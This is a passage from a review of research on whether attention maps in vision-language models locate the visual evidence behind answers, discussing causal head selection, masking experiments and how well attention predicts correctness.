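*AnswerMap* also deletes the most attended eighth of the image and asks the question again. For questions about text in photographs, this changed 19% of correct answers, compared with 8% when random regions were deleted. The paper also makes its own maps by showing the model one strip of the image at a time, and deleting the regions these maps identified changed 53% of correct answers. For more general questions, deleting the most attended regions was no more damaging than deleting random ones.

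A better way to choose heads is by their effect on the output. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate how far the score of a word would fall if a head could no longer attend to a set of image patches $R$:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R} A_j}$$

Here $G_j$ is how fast the word's score rises with the attention on token $j$, and $\bar G$ is the attention-weighted average of these rates. Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its weight on a sheep, where the rate is 2, and the rest on tokens where the rate is 0. Then $\bar G$ is 0.8 and the estimated fall is 0.4 × 1.2/0.6, or 0.8. If the 0.4 is instead on a sink with a rate of 0, the estimated fall is zero, even though the sink looks as bright on the attention map as the sheep did.

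For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, this method kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. Wahba and colleagues tested it on six models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Blocking the selected heads affected the words more than blocking heads chosen in five other ways. But their final maps show gradients instead of attention weights, partly to avoid sinks, so a SAIF-style score based on them would not measure attention.

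Many of the learned attention weights may hardly matter. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, replaced some of them with predefined values, such as random noise, and on most datasets the models did about as well as before or better. This fits with the idea that most of the useful computation happens in a small set of heads, which is a good reason not to average attention over all heads.

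Attention can be a much better guide when a model has a component trained to select the evidence. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a separate visual grounder, which is closer to a focus model than an ordinary attention head is. Masking the regions the grounder attended to most reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%.

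Even with better heads, good focus would not guarantee a right answer. Liu and colleagues found many wrong answers in which the model had attended to the evidence, and even in mosaics, a model can select the right picture and misclassify it. The first reading therefore seems right, but it leaves open whether well-chosen heads would make $a_z$ a useful predictor of correctness. When Mann and colleagues restricted their analysis to the heads that contributed most directly to the output, attention still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. But they were still measuring the shape of the maps, and those heads may not be the ones that locate the evidence.

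A fairer test would use one set of images to choose attention heads by their causal effect, and another to measure how much of their attention falls inside human-drawn boxes, separately for right and wrong answers. Comparing the effect of masking the boxes with that of masking random regions of the same size would show whether the answers depended on the evidence. None of these studies combines all these steps.
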